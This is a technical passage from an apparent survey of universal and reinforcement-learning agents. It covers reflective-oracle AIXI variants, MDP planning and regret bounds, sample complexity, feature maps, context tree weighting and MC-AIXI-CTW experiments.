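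As with a joint prior over inputs and labels, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions. Joint AIXI can therefore fail to learn an environment that returns each action as the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from the failure of unnormalised M on repeated bits. For some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts tends to zero. Under AIXI's own mixture, the corresponding probability stays above a positive constant because of dominance.

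Solomonoff's normalisation fixes this for deterministic environments, whatever actions the agent takes, just as it does for repeated bits. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for random environments.

The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a bad sequence, so it is unknown whether it would fail this way. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because the agent's policy is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so there is no useful guarantee about its actions. They prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle and has its own policy in the class it learns over. With a limit-computable oracle, a randomised program can converge to this agent's exactly optimal behaviour, which nobody has shown for AIXI itself.

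### Embedded universal prediction

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a general theory of agents that predict their own actions. Their hypotheses are universes, each of which describes the agent and its environment together. For a grain of truth, the class must include universes that contain such agents. The paper achieves this with a reflective oracle and also with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about the agents' own universal mixture:

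| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Does machine $T$ print 1 with probability above $p$? | Does the mixture give the next bit a probability above $p$? |
| Probability lost when a machine runs forever | Shared out arbitrarily between 0 and 1 | Left out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Exact, with an infinite horizon | Approximate, with a finite horizon that can grow |

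The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original theory because non-halting machines don't arbitrarily influence its predictions. But it limits how many times a machine can query the oracle per output bit, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about others. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used above, and believes the copy will make the same choice with probability $c$. It then expects $0.6c$ from cooperating and $0.2c+(1-c)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $c$ is above about 0.71. An agent that considers only what its action causes would defect, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

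The Solomonoff prior gives more weight to a program that describes two similar agents than to one that describes two unrelated agents, because code for similar agents can be reused, which makes the program shorter.

These agents therefore need not converge to a Nash equilibrium, but the paper proves that they converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This result is weaker than it may seem because the belief that supports cooperation may be wrong. An agent that always cooperates never finds out whether its copy would have defected along with it.

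Predicting one's own actions also can't fully replace planning. Self-AIXI compares only its immediate actions and relies on a learned model of its own behaviour for later ones. Wyeth and colleagues show that, with a reflective oracle, its policy belongs to the class that its self-model covers. Yet *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any fixed planning depth there are a universal machine and a computable environment for which such an agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs. The proof adapts the dogmatic prior. Suppose a large reward requires taking $\alpha$ twice in a row, and the agent is convinced it would follow $\alpha$ with $\beta$. The first $\alpha$ then looks worthless, so the agent never takes it and never discovers that it would have taken $\alpha$ again. Agents whose planning depth grows without limit and whose approximation errors shrink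 to zero avoid this failure.

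## Markov decision processes as a special case

Universal agents plan and learn over whole histories, and no history occurs twice. Most research on reinforcement learning assumes instead that the agent can see the current *state* of its environment and that nothing else about the past affects what happens next. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process (MDP). The assumption makes planning much faster and lets a learner estimate probabilities by counting.

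### The Bellman equation

A finite MDP has $S$ states and $A$ actions. An agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ gets a reward whose expected value $r(s,a)$ is between 0 and 1, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. Neither the expected reward nor the transition probability depends on how the agent reached $s$. In the general framework, the state is the latest observation.

With geometric discounting, the optimal value satisfies the Bellman equation:

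$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Bigr].$$

This is the recursive equation for AIXI's value with states in place of histories. Work on MDPs usually does not divide by the total discount, so values here lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$.

Suppose an agent in state 1 can stay, for a reward of 0.5, or move to state 2, for a reward of 0. Once in state 2, the agent remains there and receives a reward of 1 at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, always staying in state 1 has value $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. State 2 has value $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so moving has value $0+0.9\times10=9$. Staying for one step and then moving has value $0.5+0.9\times9=8.6$, so the agent should move immediately.

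Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If all values start at zero, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Stay | Move | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.355 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2.71 |

Round $n$ gives the values for an agent with $n$ steps left, so the agent should stay if it has two steps left and move if it has three. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9. The error starts at 10, so it is below 0.01 after 66 rounds.

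A round takes about $S^2A$ multiplications, which is 8 for two states and two actions, so looking 51 steps ahead takes about 400. The search through histories with two actions and two percepts had $5\times10^{30}$ branches for the same horizon. Far less computation is needed here because all histories that end in the same state share one value.

### MDPs among other environments

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, sorts environments by how much of the history the next percept depends on, extending earlier work with Hutter:

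| Class | The next percept depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli scheme | Nothing earlier | Repeated throws of a die |
| Markov chain | The last observation | A pebble that a die moves around a ring of 20 cells |
| Bandit | The latest action | A slot machine with several arms |
| MDP | The last observation and the latest action | The same pebble, but the player chooses the direction |
| $k$-order MDP | The last $k$ observations and actions | A machine that pays only if the player switches arms |
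| Partially observable MDP | The hidden state of an MDP | The pebble game with a sensor that is right 61% of the time |
| General environment | The whole history | Any of the above |

A $k$-order MDP reduces to an ordinary one if we treat each block of the last $k$ observations, with the actions between them, as a single state. The resulting MDP can have many more states. With two observations, two actions and $k=10$, it has 699,050, including the shorter blocks at the start.

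In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only a noisy or incomplete signal of the state. POMDPs include $k$-order MDPs. They also include MDPs whose probabilities change over time, because the hidden state can contain a clock.

An MDP can still contain traps, such as a choice between two doors that the agent can never undo. Legg calls an MDP *ergodic* if some policy turns it into a Markov chain in which every state can be reached from every other and the states do not follow a fixed cycle. An agent in an ergodic MDP can recover from any mistake. Bandits are ergodic, but the two-state example is not, because no action leads back from state 2.

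### How hard planning is

Even if the agent knows its environment exactly, the difficulty of planning depends on the class of environment, as Leike and Hutter summarise. Planning in finite MDPs is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

In a POMDP, the agent has to plan with its *belief*, the probability it gives to each hidden state. Suppose there are two equally likely hidden states and a sensor that is right 80% of the time. One reading raises the probability of the indicated state to 80%, and a second reading that agrees raises it to 94%. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the agent can't list their values in a table.

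Over a limited horizon, deciding whether some policy in a POMDP exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the actions only reveal information and never change the hidden state. Over an unlimited horizon, exact planning in POMDPs is undecidable.

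With discounting, the undecidability disappears if an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is enough, because a finite POMDP with known, computable probabilities is an estimable environment that never ends. But in general semicomputable environments, even an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy can be incomputable, as with AIXI on some universal machines.

### Learning by optimism

The class of ergodic MDPs admits self-optimising policies, whose future value approaches the optimum in every environment of the class. Such policies exist because states recur, so an agent can estimate their transition probabilities from repeated visits, and because mistakes made while exploring are not permanent. Self-optimisation does not guarantee any rate of convergence. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures how much reward an agent loses while learning. It uses undiscounted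 rewards and defines the regret after $T$ steps as $T\rho^*$ minus the reward received, where $\rho^*$ is the best possible long-run average reward.

Their bound depends on the *diameter* $D$. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the shortest average time. The diameter is the longest of these times over all pairs. A corridor of 20 cells in which the agent can step left or right has a diameter of 19. If some state is unreachable from another, the diameter is infinite.

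Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in episodes. At the start of each episode it makes a new plan:

1. For every state and action, it estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities from all the data so far.
2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible. After $n$ visits to a pair $(s,a)$, the plausible transition probabilities may differ from the estimates by a total of $\sqrt{14S\log(2At/\delta)/n}$, where $t$ is the current step and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. The limit for rewards has a similar form.
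3. It finds a plausible MDP and a policy that together give almost the highest average reward possible in the set.
4. It follows this policy until the visits to some pair $(s,a)$ during the episode equal the visits before it. A new episode then begins.

Step 3 uses value iteration with one extra operation. Suppose the estimated probabilities of three next states, from most to least valuable, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the algorithm may change them by a total of 0.2. It moves 0.1 from the worst state to the best, giving 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Step 4 keeps the number of plans small. With ten states and ten actions, a trillion steps require at most about 3,600 episodes.

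Optimism makes the agent try actions it knows little about. If the true MDP is in the plausible set, the predicted average reward is at least $\rho^*$, apart from a small planning error, so the agent's regret is at most the gap between the predicted and the actual reward. The agent therefore loses substantial reward only when the prediction is wrong. In that case some estimate must be inaccurate, and the visits that reduce the agent's reward also improve that estimate.

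We can now see where the size of the bound comes from. The values of two states differ by at most $D$, because an agent in the worse state can reach the better one in $D$ steps on average and forgoes at most one unit of reward per step. An error of size $e$ in the transition probabilities therefore costs at most about $De$ per step. After $n$ visits $e$ is roughly $\sqrt{S/n}$, which adds up to about $\sqrt{SN}$ over $N$ visits. The $SA$ pairs share $T$ visits between them, so the total is at most about $D\sqrt S\sqrt{SAT}=DS\sqrt{AT}$. With the constants and the logarithm, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

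$$\text{regret}\;\le\;34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}.$$

For every algorithm, there is also an MDP with the given $S$, $A$ and $D$ in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, if $S$ and $A$ are at least 10 and $D$ and $T$ are large enough.

For $S=A=10$, $D=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, the upper bound exceeds $T$, and so is useless, for about the first 12 billion steps. After a trillion steps it limits the average regret to about 0.12 per step, while the lower bound is less than a millionth per step. The theorem shows how the regret depends on the size of the problem, but it can't be used to estimate how long learning takes in practice.

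Posterior sampling explores by drawing an MDP at random instead of choosing an optimistic one. It is Thompson sampling with a prior over MDPs, and the agent draws a new MDP from the posterior at the start of each episode. Suppose an action led to a goal on 3 of 10 attempts. With a uniform prior, the drawn probability of reaching the goal averages 1/3 but is sometimes much higher, and the agent then tries the action again. To plan, the agent solves one ordinary MDP instead of searching a set of them.

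Given the data, the drawn MDP and the true one have the same probability distribution, so the best average reward in the drawn MDP equals $\rho^*$ in expectation. So with fixed-length episodes, the expected regret is again the gap between predicted and actual reward, which shrinks for the same reason as in UCRL2. This argument averages over MDPs drawn from the prior, whereas the UCRL2 bound holds for each MDP.

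### Regret bounds as of 2026

*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) narrowed the gap between the two bounds. It uses confidence limits that account for the variance of the data and obtains a regret of order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action.

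Other researchers replaced the diameter with the *bias span* $h$, the largest difference in total long-run reward between two starting states. The span never exceeds the diameter. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in state 1 earns one unit less reward than one that starts in state 2, so $h=1$, although the diameter is infinite.

The best bounds now known come from Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. Earlier algorithms had already achieved a regret of order $\sqrt{hSAT}$, which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors, but only after an enormous number of steps. The table follows the comparison by Zamir and colleagues, and the last column leaves out constants and logarithms:

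| Algorithm | Main term of the regret | Must know $h$? | Steps until optimal for $h=S=A=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (2010) | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | No | Never |
| EBF (2019), not practical to run | $\sqrt{hSAT}$ | Yes | $10^{18}$ |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | $\sqrt{hSAT}$ | No | $10^{70}$ |
| FOCUS (2026), given $h$ | $\sqrt{hSAT}$ | Yes | $10^5$ |
| FOCUS (2026), not given $h$ | $\sqrt{hSAT}$ | No | $10^6$ |

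FOCUS, the new algorithm, treats the undiscounted problem as a discounted one with $\gamma=1-1/T$. It adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions and caps the difference between any two states' values at $H$. If the span is known, $H=2h$. Otherwise $H=\sqrt{T/(S^3A)}$, which grows with the planned number of steps $T$ and reaches 10 at a million steps in this example. The guarantee starts to hold roughly when $H$ reaches the true span.

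The regret of FOCUS also adapts to how random the environment is. In a deterministic MDP with known span, the regret is of order $hSA$, or about 1,000 in the example, and grows only logarithmically with $T$.

Zamir and colleagues prove that the regret bound of any algorithm that doesn't know the span must include, besides the main term, a term of order at least $h^2SA$, compared with $hSA$ for algorithms that know the span. The proof uses two MDPs with very different spans and shows that no single algorithm can do well enough in both.

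If the diameter may be infinite, the difference is larger. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which an agent needs $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average to reach a certain state. The best average reward is 1 if the state is reachable and 1/2 if $\varepsilon=0$, which makes it unreachable. Since $\varepsilon$ may be tiny, the agent can never conclude from failed attempts that the state is unreachable. A learner that knows a bound on the span can tell when to give up, but an efficient learner that doesn't know the span has to keep trying, so its regret cannot stay logarithmic in the unreachable case.

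*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) reports a similar effect for bandits whose arms have hidden states. The regret of any consistent algorithm grows faster than $\log T$ without a bound on the bias span, but regret of order $\log T$ is possible with one.

### Counting the steps that are not near-optimal

With discounted rewards, theorists more often bound the *sample complexity*, the number of steps at which the agent's future value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, prove that for a variant of UCRL this number is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

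$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log\frac1\delta,$$

up to further logarithmic factors, if every action has at most two possible next states. For $S=A=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, which is 1% of the highest possible value, the fraction is ten million. Without the assumption about next states, their bound has an extra factor of about $S$.

The third power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from accounting for variance. In an example with two states, an error of $e$ in the probability $p$ of staying in a state causes an error of about $e/(1-\gamma)^2$ in its value. To estimate the value to within 0.1 when $\gamma=0.9$, the agent must know $p$ to within 0.001. A standard calculation that ignores the variance gives about a million visits. But the error in the value is this large only if $p$ is above 0.9, and then the outcomes vary so little that fewer than 100,000 visits are enough.

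Lattimore and Hutter also prove a lower bound of the same order for every policy. In their hard example, the agent waits in one state and then moves to another, where its action sends it to a good state or a bad one. Every action leads to the good state half the time, except one that does so slightly more often. Finding this action takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ attempts per action. The waiting state adds the remaining factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because an agent that will choose badly has a suboptimal value at every step of the wait.

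Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, drop the Markov assumption. Their agent, MERL, knows only that the true environment is one of $N$ candidates, each of which may depend on the whole history. It can't estimate transition probabilities, so it tests the candidates by their predictions of reward:

1. Among the remaining candidates, MERL finds the two that disagree most about the reward some candidate's optimal policy would earn over the next $d$ steps. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $d$ is 67.
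2. If they disagree by more than $\varepsilon/4$, it follows that policy for $d$ steps and compares the actual reward with both predictions.
3. It eliminates a candidate once its accumulated prediction errors are too large to be chance.
4. If no two candidates disagree by more than $\varepsilon/4$, it takes the best action according to the first remaining candidate.

The sample complexity has the same form as for MDPs, with $N$ in place of $SA$ and a squared logarithm. Lattimore and colleagues show that some classes of $N$ environments require this many steps, up to logarithmic factors. Legg's example with buttons illustrates why. Suppose one of 1,024 buttons always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Ten bits are enough to identify the right button, but an agent that tries the buttons in turn will press about 511 wrong ones on average.

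These two bounds show how much the Markov assumption helps. Take MDPs with ten states, ten actions and two possible next states for each state-action pair, and suppose each of the 100 unknown probabilities has one of ten values. The class has $N=10^{100}$ members, so MERL's bound is too large to be useful, while the bound for MDPs contains the factor $SA=100$. A visit to one state gives information about a single probability, and that information is evidence for or against a huge number of candidates at once.

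MERL also works for infinite classes that finitely many environments can approximate closely. For the class of all computable environments, no agent has a finite bound.

### Transition probabilities that no program can compute

Most MDPs are not in AIXI's class, even though MDPs are much simpler than general environments, because most transition probabilities are incomputable. For example, a Markov chain that moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability Omega, the halting probability, is limit-computable but not estimable, so it has no weight of its own in M.

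As with a coin whose bias is incomputable, a computable predictor can still do almost as well as one that knows the probabilities. For each state, it counts the $n$ previous visits and the $k$ of them after which the chain went to state 1. It then predicts state 1 with probability

$$\frac{k+\frac12}{n+1}.$$

These are the predictions of a Bayesian mixture over all values of the unknown probability. By a standard result, this predictor's total logarithmic loss over $n$ visits to a state exceeds that of the best fixed probability by at most $\frac12\log_2n+1$ bits. This is about 5.5 bits for 500 visits, so two states with 500 visits each add up to about 11 bits over 1,000 steps. The bound holds against the best probabilities in hindsight, so it also holds against the true ones, whether or not a program can compute them.

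By dominance, M loses at most a constant number of bits more than this predictor. If a 200-bit program computes the predictor, M loses at most about 211 bits more than someone who knows the true probabilities, with 200 bits for the program and 11 for the predictor's own excess loss. Over a million steps, the 11 bits become 21. The average excess loss per step therefore tends to zero, though this bound alone does not guarantee that M's predictions converge at every step.

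The halting-oracle prior $M^{0'}$ includes the chain whose parameter is Omega, so it replaces the logarithmic term with a constant. This saves few bits because an uncomputable parameter affects the data only through its leading digits, and each further decimal digit takes about 100 times as many observations to detect. The prior saves far more when predicting Omega's binary digits, where M loses about a million bits in a million steps.

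Planning is even less sensitive to the exact transition probabilities. In Lattimore and Hutter's two-state example, rounding a transition probability to 12 decimal places changes the value by less than $10^{-10}$ for $\gamma=0.9$. UCRL2 doesn't need computable probabilities, because it estimates them from observed counts, and its regret bound covers every finite MDP with finite diameter.

### Is the Markov assumption a restriction?

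Any environment becomes Markovian if we use the whole history as the state. The next percept then depends only on the current state and action, and the Bellman equation holds. AIXI's value is defined this way, with histories as states.

Critics answer that histories never recur when they are treated as states. Lattimore and colleagues argue that the usual methods fail in general environments for this reason, since an agent that sees every state only once cannot estimate its transition probabilities. The problem also appears in the regret bounds. The agent meets a new state at every step, so $S$ is at least $T$ and $DS\sqrt{AT}$ is larger than $T$. The diameter $D$ is infinite because the agent can never return to an earlier history.

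Critics of treating histories as states are right about learning, because the theorems about MDPs depend on a small number of recurring states, which renaming histories does not provide. Defining the state as only the last $k$ steps helps if $k$ is small. For $k=10$, with 699,050 states, two actions and a diameter of 20, the regret bound for UCRL2 exceeds the number of steps $T$ until $T$ is about $2\times10^{19}$.

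A state that leaves out too much can be just as bad. Take the machine that gives a reward of 1 if the player switches arms and 0 otherwise. A learner that treats it as having a single state and tries both arms at random finds that each gives an average reward of 1/2. It then settles on one arm and gets nothing. If the state is the last arm played, the learner can discover that switching always gives a reward of 1.

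Some violations do less harm. Jaksch and colleagues show that if the probabilities of an MDP change only a few times, restarting UCRL2 at suitable intervals keeps the regret at order $T^{2/3}$, so the average regret per step still tends to zero. But the result requires the same states to remain adequate between changes. In an environment like the switching machine, the learner needs states that contain enough of the history to predict what happens next, but little enough that they recur.

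## Learning Markov states from a history

To get states that are informative and likely to recur, an agent can use a *feature map* $\phi$, which assigns every history $h$ to one of a small number of states, $s=\phi(h)$.

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, gives examples of good maps. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the board position is a sufficient state. In classical physics, the last two observations are enough because they reveal each object's position and velocity. For a slot machine with unknown payoffs, a count of the results from each arm is enough. In a POMDP, the state can be the agent's belief about the hidden state, rounded to a finite grid. Designers usually choose such maps by hand, and Hutter wanted to automate the choice.

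### Scoring a map by code length

A map turns the history into a sequence of states, actions and rewards. If the states are Markov, the states that follow a given state and action are independent draws from one distribution, so we can compress them using their frequencies. Suppose there are $n$ draws from $m$ possible values, of which $m'$ occur. Hutter's code then has a length of

$$nH+\frac{m'-1}{2}\log_2 n+m\ \text{ bits},$$

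where $H$ is the entropy of the observed frequencies in bits per draw. Since $n$ draws determine a frequency only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, it takes about $\frac12\log_2 n$ bits to record each one, and the last follows from the others. The final $m$ bits mark which values occur.

The cost of a map adds up three code lengths:

$$\text{Cost}(\phi)=CL(\text{states}\mid\text{actions})+CL(\text{rewards}\mid\text{states, actions})+CL(\phi).$$

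The criterion has to include both the state sequence and the reward sequence. A map with a single state needs no bits to encode the states, but it leaves the rewards hard to predict. Using very many states can make the rewards easy to predict, but the transitions then take many bits to describe. The last term favours simple maps.

Suppose that an environment shows the repeating sequence 00110011… and that each reward equals the current symbol. There is only one action. Over 1,000 symbols, leaving out $CL(\phi)$ and encoding the rewards separately for each state, the costs in bits are:

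| What the state contains | States | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1,007 | 1,008 |
| The last symbol | 1,013 | 4 | 1,017 |
| The last two symbols | 16 | 8 | 24 |

The last symbol alone doesn't help predict the next one, because 0 and 1 follow each symbol equally often. The last two symbols determine the next one: 1 follows 00 and 01, and 0 follows 11 and 10. A state with three symbols would also take 24 bits, because only four of the eight possible triples occur. The shorter memory is then preferred because its $CL(\phi)$ is smaller.

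The criterion can still select a poor map. Suppose each observation is a cue, left or right with equal probability, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it then chooses that side. It chooses at random for 1,000 steps. A map that stores the cue makes every reward predictable, but encoding the cues as states takes about 1,000 bits. The total is about 1,040 bits, compared with 1,015 for a map that stores nothing. The criterion therefore selects the map without memory, and an agent using that map gets half the possible reward.

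Hutter also proposes a version that sums over all possible state sequences, so that only the rewards need encoding. It doesn't help here, because nobody can predict the rewards from the actions alone. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) leaves out the code length of the states. In the cue example, this leaves 16 bits for the map that keeps the cue and 1,013 for the one that doesn't.

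### Searching for a map

Hutter's search changes a map by splitting one state into several or merging several into one. When each state is a recent piece of the history, a split extends it by one older symbol. The search keeps every change that lowers the cost and accepts a change that raises it by $d$ bits with probability $2^{-d}$.

The search must sometimes accept a worse map, as in the 0011 example. Starting from no memory, the first split increases the code length by 9 bits, so the search accepts it about once in 500 attempts. Splitting one of the two new states then reduces the code length to about 520 bits, and splitting the other reduces it to 24. If the reward depends on a symbol ten steps back, the search may have to accept many worse maps before it finds a better one.

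Once it has a map, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from counts and solves the Bellman equation. To encourage exploration, it adds an imaginary state with a very high reward and assigns rarely tried actions a higher probability of leading there.

The universal mixture M keeps some weight on every hypothesis, so a wrong early preference adds only a bounded number of bits to its loss. An agent using this method commits to one map, so it has no such guarantee if the search stops at a poor one.

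### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens introduced in 1995, avoids the search by averaging over all maps that are binary trees of a certain kind. Each tree branches on the bits of the history, from the latest backwards. It can stop at a different depth on each branch, so it can use a long context after some histories and a short one after others. Each leaf is a state with its own probability for the next bit.

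The number of trees grows extremely fast with the maximum depth $D$. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 677 of depth at most 4, and more than 200 billion of depth at most 6. CTW computes the exact mixture over all of them by updating only $D+1$ nodes per bit.

Each node $c$ stands for a context and counts the zeros and ones that have followed it. Let $KT(c)$ be the probability of these bits under the counting rule $(k+\frac12)/(n+1)$, known as the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. The weighted probability of a node is then

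$$P(c)=\tfrac12\,KT(c)+\tfrac12\,P(c0)\,P(c1),$$

where $c0$ and $c1$ are the contexts with one older bit added. At the maximum depth, $P(c)=KT(c)$. The first term covers trees that stop at $c$, and the second covers trees that branch there. Multiplying $P(c0)$ by $P(c1)$ combines every subtree on one side with every subtree on the other, so the value at the root is a sum over all trees.

The halves also give each tree a prior weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. *bacontrees* (2026), a software package for Bayesian context trees, includes CTW as a special case with a particular choice of node weights.

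On the repeating sequence 0011, the tree with all four two-bit contexts loses about 19 bits over 1,000 symbols, or about 5 bits per context. The tree has seven nodes, so by dominance CTW with a maximum depth of 96 loses at most about $19+7=26$ bits. With a maximum depth of 2, the bound is 22 bits, so allowing 94 more levels raises the bound by only 4 bits. A tree that uses only the last bit loses about 1,010 bits.

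### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. The agent replaces AIXI's universal mixture with context tree weighting (CTW) and its exhaustive planning with random simulations.

The agent encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits. Actions are part of the context, but the agent updates the counts only for percept bits, so the mixture takes actions as inputs, as AIXI's does. Each bit of the percept has its own context tree. In noughts and crosses, for example, a percept has 18 observation bits and 3 reward bits, so the agent uses 21 trees.

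To choose an action, the agent runs simulations with an algorithm called ρUCT, which builds a search tree of possible futures. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current history, the agent follows the search tree. It samples percepts from the CTW mixture and, at each history $h$, takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

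2. When it reaches a history not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. It chooses random actions from there until it reaches the planning horizon.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average at every history it passed through.

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward found so far after action $a$, $T$ counts visits, $m$ is the number of steps remaining, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so the search keeps checking them but spends most simulations on promising ones. The mixture also updates on the simulated percepts, so the search can account for the value of information within its horizon.

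With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to those of an exhaustive search. In noughts and crosses, an exhaustive search over nine steps, with 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations at each step, would have about $10^{47}$ branches, whereas the agent used 2,500 simulations per move.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. It first explored, mostly at random in the early steps, and then played 5,000 steps without forced exploration. The table gives the experience and computation it needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on eight of them:

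| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four identical-looking cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Tiger, but the agent must first stand up | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid with no useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
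| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to keep playing scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. Scissors breaks even on average against random play, and the opponent takes three rounds on average to play rock. The agent then wins a point with paper, so it averages one point every four rounds, which is the 0.25 in the table. A simpler planner, which averages random continuations after each possible first action, scored 0.20. In the longer tiger problem, the simpler planner scored −0.97 instead of 3.97, because the agent has to listen while seated, then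 stand up, then open a door.

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent sees only the nearby walls and a few signals about food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Across the test problems, MC-AIXI-CTW matched or outperformed U-Tree and Active-LZ, two earlier agents that also learn from histories.

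These problems are small, but some still needed a lot of data, such as five million steps for a three-card game. Veness and colleagues state that the agent would do badly where no tree of bounded depth predicts well, and that expecting it to handle real images or sound would be unrealistic.

The agent's planning is also much weaker than AIXI's. The horizons in the tests were between 2 and 12 steps, so the search couldn't account for the value of information that would only become useful later, and the agent needed a separate rule for random exploration. In Pac-Man, it acted at random on almost every step at first, and the probability of a random action halved about every 69,000 steps.

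The theory covers $k$-order MDPs, in which only the last $k$ steps matter. If the trees are deep enough, the total expected squared prediction error after $n$ steps is at most of order $\log n$, whereas for M it stays below a constant if the environment's probabilities are estimable. If the trees are deep enough and the agent can recover from any mistake, there is good reason to expect its average reward to approach the optimum as its lifetime and planning horizon grow. Veness and colleagues concede that their argument for this is not completely rigorous, because CTW averages over uncountably many parameter values and the theorem they use covers only countable classes.

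### Adding features and new models

A context tree has to branch on recent bits before older ones. Suppose the observations are coin flips and each reward repeats the observation from ten steps ago. A tree must then learn at least 1,024 contexts separately, even though the reward depends on only one of the ten observations.

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng's agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, lets the tree branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, such as "was the observation ten steps ago a 1?" This question alone splits histories into the two contexts the example needs. The questions are written in a formal logic, so a designer can also use them to add background knowledge. With $D$ questions, the tree averages over about $2^{2^D}$ models (about $10^{308}$ for ten questions) in time proportional to $D$.

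Since even this is too slow for a very large set of questions, the agent first selects the useful ones. For each possible reward, it looks for states and actions that make that reward unusually likely, and discards questions that don't help identify those states and actions. The threshold is lower for rare rewards, because ordinary selection methods tend to miss them. The agent repeats this on random subsets of the questions and keeps the questions that survive often enough. Then it plans with ρUCT. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling an epidemic in a large contact network.

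The selected questions stay fixed, so more data cannot make up for a missing one. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, let a human operator supply new models while the agent is running. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, weights each model by how well it predicts the rewards. When a new model arrives, the agent gives it the weight

$$\nu_i\,e^{-\eta L_t},$$

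where $\nu_i$ is the model's prior weight, $\eta$ a learning rate and $L_t$ the agent's own total logarithmic loss so far. The new model therefore starts as if it had always predicted exactly as well as the agent.

For example, if $\eta=1$ and the initial models' prior weights sum to 1, the first new model, with $\nu_i=0.1$, gets about 9% of the total weight, whether it arrives after a hundred steps or a million. If it then gives each reward twice the probability that the other models do, it has more than half the weight after four more steps. The agent can also drop old models when it runs out of memory.

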